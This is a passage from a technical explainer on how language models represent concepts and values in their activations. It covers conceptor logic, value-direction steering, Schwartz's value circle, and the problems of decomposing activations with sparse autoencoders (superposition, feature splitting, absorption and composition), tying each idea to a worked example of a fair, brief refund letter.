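where *r* is the average squared strength of the concept's activations along that axis. With an aperture of 1, an axis with *r* = 9 keeps 0.9 of its strength and one with *r* = 1/9 keeps 0.1. An ordinary subspace would keep all or nothing, so a conceptor is a soft subspace.

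Conceptors have their own versions of logical operations:

NOT C = I − C

C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

C OR B = NOT (NOT C AND NOT B)

If two conceptors have the same axes and keep fractions *c* and *b* along one of them, AND keeps *cb* ÷ (*c* + *b* − *cb*). Suppose that conciseness mainly uses one direction, and writing in German mainly uses another at right angles to it:

| Fraction kept | Concise | German | Concise AND German | Concise OR German |
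|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Direction 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

AND keeps a direction only if both concepts use it. The conciseness conceptor blocks most of direction 2 and the German conceptor blocks most of direction 1, so only a tenth of each direction remains. If the fractions were exactly 1 and 0, nothing would remain. Widening the aperture to *a* = 10 raises the fractions of 0.1 to about 0.92, but the conceptors then let almost everything through and hardly steer the model.

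Concepts at right angles are the easiest case for adding vectors but the worst for AND, because AND finds what two concepts have in common, while a user who asks for a short letter in German wants both qualities in full. OR keeps both directions but doesn't require an activation to use both, so an activation that is concise and English would pass through almost unchanged along the direction for concision. AND makes more sense for concepts that overlap, such as "casual" and "empathetic", if the aim is to strengthen what they share.

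NOT is similarly limited as a model of the ban on the lawsuit. It weakens the directions that activations about lawsuits use most, and a letter about a refund may need some of the same directions, such as those for customers and complaints. A researcher could try to protect these with "refund AND NOT lawsuit", but this would also weaken any direction that the two topics share, so the letter could lose some of its content about the refund.

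## How values are represented and how they overlap

Anyone can check whether the letter stays under 100 words and leaves out the lawsuit. It is harder to judge whether the refund is fair, because people disagree about fairness and the model may have applied a standard that the user never saw. Researchers look for values much as they look for other concepts, by searching for directions in activation space. Most study single labels such as "security" or "honesty".

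### Extracting a value direction

A value direction can be a difference between average activations, like most steering vectors, or the weights of a linear classifier trained to recognise the value. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, used a classifier in a method they call ConVA. It estimates the probability that an activation *e* expresses the value as

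P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The value direction is *w* divided by its length.

The choice of texts can affect what a classifier learns to detect. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value "security", the two groups shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words. The words found only in the "security" texts included "digital", "online" and "financial", so a classifier could have done well by detecting computers and banking. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value while keeping the same scenario and sentence structure, which raised the number of shared words to 17.

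Some of the confusion may remain. When converted into vocabulary scores, Llama 3 8B's direction for "achievement" promoted "perseverance" and "persistence", which fit the value. The direction for "security" promoted "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing", which suggests software.

To steer the model, ConVA adds the smallest multiple of the direction that raises the classifier's probability to a chosen level P₀:

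amount to add = (ln(P₀ ÷ (1 − P₀)) − w · e − b) ÷ length of w

Suppose *w* has length 2, *b* is 0 and *w · e* is −1, so the classifier gives the value a probability of 27 per cent. Raising this to 90 per cent takes (2.2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.6 units of the direction. ConVA changes the activations only if a separate network first finds that the prompt concerns the value. GPT-4o graded the answers and found the target value more often with ConVA than with the other methods tested. But the classifier also determines when the change is large enough, so if it had learned "digital" instead of "security", it would accept an activation that had moved only towards "digital".

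### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that reliably makes a model's answers fairer need not be the model's representation of fairness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small push *v*, the change in the model's output scores is approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. If the scores ignore some direction *v₀*, then *Jv₀* = 0 and

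J(v + v₀) = Jv

so *v* and *v* + *v₀* have the same effect. For example, if an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically, although their cosine is only about 0.2.

The argument requires directions that don't affect the output, so Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for them in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, testing five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. This is not very surprising, since a random direction among thousands is unlikely to affect politeness much. They also compared two ways of extracting a vector. For positive sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet the outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.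 However, the outputs would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so the comparison is convincing only if both vectors change the output substantially compared with the unsteered model.

### Twenty values on a circle

Relations between values provide a more demanding test than the effect of one vector. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Caring for the people close to you is next to concern for equality and justice for everyone, while the freedom to choose your own actions is opposite obedience to rules. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, asked whether steering vectors for these values form the same circle. With 20 values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the expected similarity of two values is

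expected similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

For each value, the researchers used 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one neutral answer. They extracted one vector per value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each, and calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. Subtracting the average removes whatever all value-laden answers have in common. A negative cosine therefore means that two values are less alike than a typical pair, not that the model treats them as opposites.

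For Qwen3.5 9B, the table gives the rank correlation between these cosines and the expected similarities. The last column gives the percentage-point increase in how often the steered base model chose the answer that expressed the value.

| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Difference of means, using SAE items | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
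| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Trained on answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Trained on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Estimated from a training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The vectors in the last three rows were trained only to make the desired answer more likely. They steer nearly as well as the others but show almost none of the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that these training methods can produce any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model uses it to represent the value. Noise could also explain the weak match to the circle. If training the same vector twice on different examples gave two unrelated directions, neither would match the circle, even if each contained some of the value. The steering results are less comparable for Llama 3.1 8B, where these three methods gained 6.0 to 7.5 points and the best of the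 others gained 19.9.

The correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks, so the values are far from forming a perfect circle. Some of the correlation may also come from the labels. Most of the examples are based on real arguments, which can express several values at once, and two values that share examples will have similar vectors whatever the model represents. When the researchers preferred examples with a single label, which then made up about half of the data, the correlation for the best method fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for raw activations also fell, to 0.12, and the researchers attribute part of the drop to the different sample. But the raw activations came from the same examples, so shared labels would have inflated both figures.

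Behavioural evidence makes the circle more credible. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards one value and measured how often it chose answers that expressed each of the other 19. If the circle is right, the effect should decline steadily from neighbouring values to opposite ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline, the vectors based on differences between activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen, while the other three scored between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama, the other three scored below zero, so steering with them tended to promote conflicting values more than compatible ones.

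Two vectors that both "make the model fair" may therefore represent different things. One might increase the model's concern for other people generally, while the other might only favour whichever answer offers more money. Both would improve the offer to the older customer, but if a customer demanded more than the toaster had cost, only the second would push the model towards paying.

All the methods matched Schwartz's circle of values less well after instruction tuning. The circle describes which values tend to go together in people, and a model could match it perfectly while giving the most weight to power, so the weaker match doesn't mean that tuning made the model's values worse.

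### From abstract values to concrete cases

To offer a fair refund, a model has to connect the general idea of fairness to a specific amount for a specific customer. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied such connections in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using ten values that included equality, integrity and curiosity. The researchers trained linear probes on general statements about each value, then applied them to stories about events and to step-by-step reasoning about decisions. For example, one story illustrates curiosity without using the word, by describing children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it.

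In all six models, the probes generally responded more strongly to texts about their own value than to texts about other values, even when the texts were stories or decisions. The models therefore represent an abstract value and its concrete instances in partly the same way. The probes' directions also worked for steering, unlike those of the unrestricted probes for coloured shapes. Adding a value's direction made a model more likely to judge that a story involved that value and to choose the action that fitted it.

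Steering did not change the models' judgments about the abstract statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, or that the statements lie in a region where steering has no visible effect. The second explanation is simpler. The models' answers on the abstract statements were already nearly certain, whereas the researchers had removed such clear-cut cases from the stories and decisions. Steering that raises a probability from 50 to 73 per cent would raise one of 99 per cent only to 99.6. A fair comparison would need abstract statements on which the models' answers are as uncertain as they are on the stories and decisions.

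### Different kinds of good

In language models, values also overlap with judgments that people keep separate. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish between different kinds of good, such as a good deed, a good sentence and a good watch. They wrote 68 sentences that varied independently in how moral the described act was and how many grammatical errors the sentence contained. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to another about paying for clean water.

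Closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed much less of this effect for grammar, but more for economic value. In another 68 sentences, which placed a watch or clock of known price at the scene of a good or bad deed, GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.46 with the morality of the deed. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for the economic value of each sentence, so a model could reasonably have considered the deed as well as the watch or clock, and because Cho and colleagues compared the ratings with shop prices instead of asking people to do the same task.

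An intervention gives better evidence that the overlap affects the model's judgments. The researchers extracted a moral direction *v* of length one and reversed that part of each activation *x*:

new activation = x − 2(x · v)v

In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. It also improved the grammar ratings. Just removing the moral part had no reliable effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

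This kind of overlap could distort a refund, because a fair amount depends on what the product was worth. If the customer's complaint described a cruel act near the toaster, the model might assign the toaster a lower value and offer a smaller refund.

### Neurons and attention heads that serve several values

Some researchers look for the parts of the network that process a value. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to answer everyday questions as someone who held a value or its opposite. They then selected the neurons (single units in the MLPs) that were active at least 3 percentage points more often in one case than in the other. Strengthening the neurons for a value and suppressing those for its opposite made the answers express the value more strongly.

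In Gemma 2 9B, however, a rival method did better for self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement. Su and colleagues attribute this to the enjoyment of life, which Schwartz's theory places in both self-enhancement and openness to change. Such neurons may also be involved only when the model is playing a role. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) lists separate neurons for values that a prompt requests and those a model expresses without being asked.

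Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, studied attention heads in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each of six qualities, including harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness, they trained a probe on each head's output and selected the 15 per cent of heads with the most accurate probes. Suppressing the heads selected for honesty in Qwen3 8B reduced the share of honest answers from 68 to 21 per cent, while suppressing the same number of random heads reduced it to 57 per cent.

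The selected heads overlap far more than they would by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so 15 per cent is about 154. Two random selections of that size would share about 23 heads, but the selections for harmlessness and honesty share 95. This overlap undermines the paper's mathematical argument that adding value directions should improve every value at once, because the argument depends on values sharing few heads.

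For the shared heads, Ma and colleagues measured the angle between the directions for each pair of values. Directions less than 90 degrees apart reinforce each other, and directions more than 90 degrees apart partly cancel. The average angles were:

| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Helpfulness and honesty | Harmlessness and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64° | 84° | 94° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66° | 83° | 94° |
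| Qwen3 8B | 72° | 80° | 87° |
| Qwen3 4B | 69° | 79° | 89° |

The directions for harmlessness and honesty are, on average, close to a right angle apart, which means they are unrelated. Ma and colleagues report that the two conflict in a small subset of heads, with angles between 90 and 120 degrees, and suggest that this may reflect a fundamental tension. But two random directions in a head's 128 dimensions would usually be between 80 and 100 degrees apart, so many of the apparent conflicts could be chance. The directions also came from different datasets, one of conversations about harmful requests and one of trivia questions that invite common misconceptions, and this difference alone could make them look unrelated.

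The angles also don't predict the effect of steering towards all six qualities together. On one set of questions, the share of harmless answers rose from 58 to 64 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, where the directions for harmlessness and honesty conflict slightly, and fell from 66 to 60 per cent in Qwen3 8B, where they don't. With only 200 questions, both changes could be noise. A better test of the conflict would use questions that force a model to choose between harmlessness and honesty, such as a customer's question about how to disable a toaster's safety switch.

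### Phrases that combine values

No known study tests whether a model's representation of "fair refund", "helpful but honest" or "human values" can be predicted from the directions for the individual words. The closest work adds vectors for personality traits together and examines the model's output, with mixed results. In *PERSONA* (2026), the "inventive" vector raised a model's carelessness score by 0.7 points, the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in one open model. The traits reinforced each other in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and the traits interfered destructively in 40. In all 40, both traits were ones the model showed only when steered. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* cites a 2024 study in which adding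 vectors for abstract safety concepts mostly failed.

A test of a phrase would instead have to start from the model's activations as it reads the words. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) provides a template, although it concerns the components of AI agents, such as planning and memory. It measures how each component shifts an agent's behaviour, then compares the sum of two components' separate shifts with the shift they produce together. The median cosine between the summed and joint shifts was 0.90 in the main experiment but 0.63 in another environment.

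For "helpful but honest", a researcher could give a model the same letter to write under four instructions, which ask it to be helpful, honest, both or neither. The part that the single values do not explain is

interaction = both − helpful − honest + neither

where each term is the average activation under that instruction. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, "neither" is (0, 0), "helpful" is (2, 0) and "honest" is (0, 2). If the values simply add up, "both" will be (2, 2). If the model gives honesty priority, it might be (1, 2.2) instead. The interaction is then (−1, 0.2), which shows that helpfulness has lost half its strength, although the cosine between (1, 2.2) and (2, 2) is still 0.94. The researcher should therefore report the interaction itself as well as the cosine.

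Word order can also test whether a model represents a compound description as the sum of its value directions. "Helpful but honest" suggests that honesty should take priority if the two conflict, and "honest but helpful" suggests the reverse, but the sum is the same for both. If the model's activations for the two phrases differ, a researcher could patch those from "helpful but honest" into a run with "honest but helpful" and see whether the model becomes more willing to tell a customer something unwelcome, such as that the warranty has expired.

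"Fair refund" needs a different test, because the noun helps determine what "fair" means. A researcher could extract directions for "fair" from texts about trials, wages and exam marks, and check whether they predict the change in activations from "a refund" to "a fair refund". The test would also have to distinguish fairness from generosity. If the older customer had used the toaster for two years before it broke, a fair refund might be half the price. Steering towards fairness, but not towards generosity, should then lower an offer of a full refund.

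"Human values" can mean the values people actually hold or humane values, and Schwartz's circle could help show which meaning a model represents. If it is the first, the activation at "values" should lean about equally towards all 20 value directions, including power. If it is the second, the activation should lean towards benevolence and concern for everyone, and away from power, which is on the other side of the circle. The meaning may well depend on context, so a researcher could compare a historian's sentence about human values with a company's instruction to respect them. Patching the activation at "values" from one text into the other would show whether the difference affects which values the model applies.

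## Why one activation can be broken into parts in several ways

A researcher looking for "fair" and "refund" in an activation has to divide one list of numbers into contributions from separate concepts. Often several divisions fit the list equally well, so even a perfect reconstruction of the activation may not show whether it represents two concepts or one.

### More concepts than dimensions

Neural networks usually have distributed representations, in which each concept affects many numbers and each number reflects many concepts. This alone causes no ambiguity. If the directions for "fair" and "brief" are at right angles, a dot product with each direction recovers that concept's strength exactly, even when each number responds to both concepts.

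This ambiguity arises when concepts outnumber dimensions. An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs far more concepts than that. *Superposition* means storing the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder can still estimate each concept's strength to within a stated error.

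The overlaps can be small. The survey cites a bound showing that 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions must include at least one pair whose cosine is 0.015 or more in absolute value. If all the overlaps were about that large, one active concept would barely change the reading of another. But 100 active concepts, with overlaps of random sign, would typically shift the reading by 0.15, ten times as much as one concept would.

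Superposition works because most concepts are absent from most texts. In an extreme case, a model could store "lawsuit" and "apology" in a single number, as +1 and −1, with a decoder that treats any positive number as a lawsuit and any negative one as an apology. If each concept appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, both appear in only one text in 10,000, and the decoder is right about all the others. When both appear, they cancel to 0 and the decoder detects neither. Training on ordinary text does little to prevent such a rare error, but the refund instruction contains both concepts and would cause it every time.

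The result also depends on the decoder. In this example, the best linear decoder explains only half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are, while the non-linear one explains nearly all of it. More generally, if a single linear map has to read every combination of *k* active concepts, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with *k*². For methods that search for the sparsest explanation, it need only grow roughly with *k*. A linear probe is therefore likely to lose accuracy first on descriptions with many parts.

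### Two exact readings

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping concepts by assuming that only a few are active at once. It computes

a = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂a + b

where *x* is the model's activation and *x̂* is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of the matrix W₂ is one dictionary item, usually of length one, and the list *a* contains a weight for every item. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, *b* and *c* to minimise

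loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the weights in a)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Top-K version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest weights. Neither version labels its items, so researchers usually name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly.

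Now suppose the dictionary contains "fair" as (1, 0), "brief" as (0, 1) and a third item, "fair and brief", as (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). A request for a fair and brief letter produces the activation (1, 1). Two readings rebuild it exactly:

1 × "fair" + 1 × "brief" = (1, 1), with a total weight of 2

1.41 × "fair and brief" = (1, 1), with a total weight of 1.41

Combining half of each reading also gives (1, 1), with a total weight of about 1.71. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is lowest for the single item. "Fair" and "brief" then get a weight of 0, and a monitor that checks the item for "fair" will miss a request for fairness. Training a Top-K autoencoder similarly favours the single item, because using it leaves a slot free for something else.

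The penalty favors short descriptions, which are convenient for people reading the dictionary, but it doesn't indicate whether the model's later layers use fairness and brevity separately.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can carve up concepts badly.

In *feature splitting*, the dictionary has items for special cases but none for the general concept. It might have separate items for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. Similarly, it could contain "fair refund", "fair wage" and "fair trial" but not "fair". A researcher who found only "fair refund" would underestimate how widely the model uses fairness, and steering with that item might change only the model's responses about refunds.

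*Feature absorption* causes a general item to miss some of the cases it should cover. An item for female names may not activate on "Lily" because a more specific item already covers that name. Similarly, an item for "compensation" might activate on vouchers and free repairs but not on refunds. A company that used this item to check whether its assistant was promising compensation would then miss refunds, the most common kind.

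*Feature composition* combines independent concepts into one item, such as "red triangle" instead of separate items for "red" and "triangle". The item for "fair and brief" is another example. Suppressing it to get a longer letter might also make the letter less fair.

A strong penalty can also erase the specific concepts and keep the general one. *HiPACE* (2026), which counts this as absorption too, calculates when it becomes the cheaper choice in an artificial dataset:

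critical penalty = α²k ÷ (k − 1)

Here *k* is the number of specific concepts active together, and α is how much each adds to what they share. Suppose "refund" and "apology" each add 0.5 to a shared direction for "remedy". Using only the item for "remedy" avoids one penalty but leaves an error of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so it is worthwhile whenever the penalty is above 0.5. The reading would then show that the letter offers a remedy, but not which one.

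Some concepts need more than one item. A ReLU item is active on one side of a flat boundary, but a fair refund lies between too little and too much. If the amounts lie along a line in activation space, no single boundary separates the fair ones from the rest. Two items together can pick out the fair amounts, one active above the lower limit and the other below the upper limit. Unfair amounts lie at both ends of the line, and by a theorem of Zhang and colleagues, no group of such items can be jointly active at both ends but not in the middle. A researcher who looks for one item per concept may therefore find "fair" spread over two items and "unfair" over two others.

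### Dictionaries built to keep the parts

One remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to rebuild the activation using only its own items. The smallest has too few items to cover special cases, so it tends to keep general concepts. Tree SAE goes further and assigns each specific item a parent. An item for "refund" can be active only when its parent, say "compensation", is active too, so it can't be active in place of the parent.

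Cao and colleagues also used a stricter test for whether two items are parent and child. Earlier work mostly required the parent to be active whenever the child was. By that standard, an item for times, such as "today" and "morning", counted as the parent of an item for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time item was weakly active on those words. The new test also requires both items to align with a probe for the child's concept.

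On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 items, Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders on splitting and absorption and slightly worse on composition. Both beat Top-K autoencoders on all three. Tree SAE rebuilt activations more accurately than either and found far more parent–child pairs that passed the new test. The larger number of pairs is weaker evidence for Tree SAE than it seems, because its training loss pushes parents and children towards the alignment that the test measures.

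A tree also fits compound descriptions poorly, because it allows each item only one parent and "fair and brief" has two. If "fair" is chosen as the parent, the tree keeps "fair" active but does nothing to keep "brief" active.

Other remedies change the penalty or the decoder. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a penalty that treats each text separately, and adds a term that encourages consistency across texts. It reports that this reduces both problems without worsening reconstruction. *PolySAE* (2026) lets the decoder add terms for items that are active together, so it could represent "fair refund" as "fair" plus "refund" plus a correction. This suits phrases in which the noun changes the adjective's meaning.

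Researchers can also fix the list of concepts in advance. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues did this for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026). They gave each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own block of ten numbers and trained the decoder on about 1,500 prompts. They then changed brown hair to blond in settings where no training prompt had combined blond hair with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair changed correctly in all of them, though other details sometimes changed too. They concede that hair colour may be an easy case. With this method, "fair" would have its own block only because a researcher put it on the list, so the block can't show whether the model itself represents fairness as a unit.

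### Is there one correct dictionary?

Two dictionaries can both rebuild a model's activations well but break them into different parts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data may yield different concepts. Good scores don't show which dictionary is right. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which some autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

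*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case that a correct dictionary exists. Its example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is convenient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which then takes a phrase like "sidewalktree without sidewalk". A vocabulary that has to cover many situations with few words will therefore tend to include "tree" and "sidewalk".

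Their theorem shows that if activations are sparse sums of concepts, and texts combine those concepts freely enough, only one efficient dictionary describes them all. Any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many items for some texts. However, the theorem applies only to dictionaries in which no activation has two sparse descriptions, and the three-item dictionary for "fair" and "brief" doesn't meet that condition. The theorem therefore doesn't help someone choose between the descriptions that a dictionary with redundant items allows for the same activation.

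Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, from Google and Nvidia, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. About 70 per cent of the items in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their items. The figure was at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

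These figures count two items as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. The cosine between "fair" and "fair and brief" is 0.707, so the part and the compound could be counted as the same concept. Comparing items by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave somewhat lower figures of 60 and 66 per cent for the two models. The overlap between dictionaries is probably real, but it doesn't show that the shared items are the simplest parts.

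The theory also predicts that general concepts lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. This happened with an item for words beginning with "a", which small and very large dictionaries recovered better than medium-sized ones. Medium-sized dictionaries no longer did worse when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active items as the largest, so overly strict sparsity seems to cause at least some splitting.

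More data or a larger dictionary can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every request for a brief letter also asked for a fair one, the activations would contain no evidence of which part represents brevity and which represents fairness. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionaries recover concepts reliably when the presence or absence of one concept doesn't change the range of values the others can take. A researcher studying the refund instruction should therefore collect texts that ask for fairness without brevity and texts that ask for brevity without fairness.

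### Whether the parts survive combination

Until recently, researchers mostly judged extracted concepts one at a time. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, argued that the concepts should also combine:

"small white birds" = w₁ × "small birds" + w₂ × "white birds"

where both weights are positive. They tested this on CLIP's vectors for pictures of birds, by checking how well scores for the separate concepts predicted whether a picture showed the combination. When they averaged the vectors of labelled pictures to get each concept, the average precision was 0.81. Concepts that PCA found without labels scored 0.66, and random directions scored 0.45. CLIP's vectors therefore did combine reasonably well, but the usual methods failed to find the directions that made this visible.

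Stein and colleagues noticed that concepts that can go together, such as "red" and "sphere", were roughly at right angles, while alternatives such as "red" and "blue" were not. Their method builds in this pattern by finding all the colours, removing the space they occupy, and then searching what is left for shapes. It scored a perfect 1.00 on simple coloured shapes but only 0.65 on the birds, no better than PCA. Such a search would reject "fair and brief" as a separate attribute because it lies at 45 degrees to both "fair" and "brief". A weighted sum is also a modest standard for composition because it leaves out binding.

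Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, applied a similar requirement to sparse autoencoders. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should activate items for the colour and leave the items for "shovel" active. They first checked this on artificial activations built by adding known directions. When the dictionary was large enough, the items active for two concepts together closely matched those active for each one separately, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 1 on three measures.

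They then placed up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns, in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel", and recorded which items were active at the noun. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original items were no longer active, and the loss grew as they added adjectives.

Absorption does not seem to be the main reason, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption, lost items in much the same way. In the smallest Gemma model, up to about 60 per cent of the lost items had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun. About 80 per cent of those had faded to near the activation threshold, and few had become strongly negative.

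The measure counts weak and strong items equally, so the loss of meaning may be much smaller than the loss of items. Some loss is also appropriate, since "apple" should lose its redness in "peeled apple". Adding a neutral word, as in "a certain shovel", would show how much of the change comes from the added length alone. Still, under the compositional theory, "refund" should make a stable contribution to every phrase, and the active items don't show one. Either the models change the noun more than that theory allows, or the dictionaries divide its activation differently in each phrase.

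### Adding up the effects

Even if the same items stay active, their effects on the output may not add up, because the model's later layers are non-linear. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how far the items' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active items at one layer and token. They removed different subsets of these, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and recorded how the output changed. They fitted a simple model to 256 subsets,

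response = constant + sum of the separate effects of the retained items

and tested it on 128 others. The *residual* is the share of the variation in the response that this formula leaves unexplained. They did this for six behaviours, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The median residual was between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so separate effects explained most of the variation. Adding a term for each pair of items improved the predictions in every combination. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

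A small residual can hide a large interaction between two items. Suppose a score rises by 2 when only "fair" is retained, by 1 when only "brief" is retained, and by 2 when both are. The separate effects sum to 3, which overstates the joint effect by half, yet the residual over the four possible subsets is only 9 per cent. One such pair would be even easier to miss among 16 items.

Effects also added up less well in earlier layers. In Mistral, the residual for copying a name was 18 per cent at layer 8 and 2 per cent at layer 24. This is partly because an early change passes through more of the network before the output. Halving the changes usually brought the effects closer to a simple sum.

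In a harder test, Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 different combinations of 16 published steering directions and measured its accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions. The directions' separate effects left 64 per cent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39 per cent. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the measure, since accuracy changes only when steering is strong enough to switch an answer between right and wrong. Even so, someone who has tested a "fair" direction and a "brief" direction separately should test them together before relying on both.

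Near-additive effects also occur outside autoencoders. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) disabled three groups of model components in different combinations. The groups' separate effects explained 57.2 per cent of the variation in the results, and including the measured interactions between groups raised this only to 57.8 per cent. More than 40 per cent of the variation remained unexplained in both cases.

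### What causal tests can narrow down

Interventions can sometimes distinguish between two decompositions that both reconstruct an activation exactly. Ma and colleagues took the autoencoder's 16 contributions for each prompt and mixed them at random into 16 others that spanned the same space and had the same sum, so both sets described the activation equally well. The autoencoder's contributions had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In Mistral, the gap was wide for verb agreement (2.2 against 12.0 per cent) but almost absent for comparing numbers (6.5 against 6.6 per cent). This is good evidence that the learned contributions suit the model's later computation better than arbitrary ones.

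However, random mixtures are easier to rule out than a sensible alternative dictionary, such as one that merges "fair" and "brief" instead of listing them separately. The test also can't distinguish between sets of parts where the later layers respond linearly, because every way of dividing the activation then gives a residual of zero.

The items a causal test picks are also not necessarily the best for detecting a concept. Across ten language models and 15 tasks, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) found that methods based on activations were particularly good at detecting a concept, while methods based on gradients (how the output responds to small changes) were best at changing behaviour. Directions can also overlap, so pushing along "fair" also pushes along any direction close to it, such as "generous". *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026)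 shows in a simplified model that these side effects stay small when the directions are almost at right angles.

In the example of the fair and brief letter, a researcher could subtract the "fair" component, (1, 0), from the activation (1, 1). If later layers use the two demands separately, the letter should become less fair but stay just as short. If they depend on a unit that responds only when both demands are present, removing either one should affect the letter as much as removing both. A model could also contain both mechanisms, with one layer using "fair" alone to set the refund and another using the pair to choose the tone. The activation would then have no single correct division, and the better one would depend on which part of the letter the researcher wanted to explain.

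## Translating activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a list of weighted dictionary items. Like a plain sum of concepts, this list does not record which customer gets which remedy, unless training happened to produce an item for that pairing, such as "older customer receives refund". A sentence can express the pairing in ordinary words, and swapping two of them expresses the opposite pairing. Sentences can also express conditions, as in "do not mention the lawsuit unless the customer asks about it".

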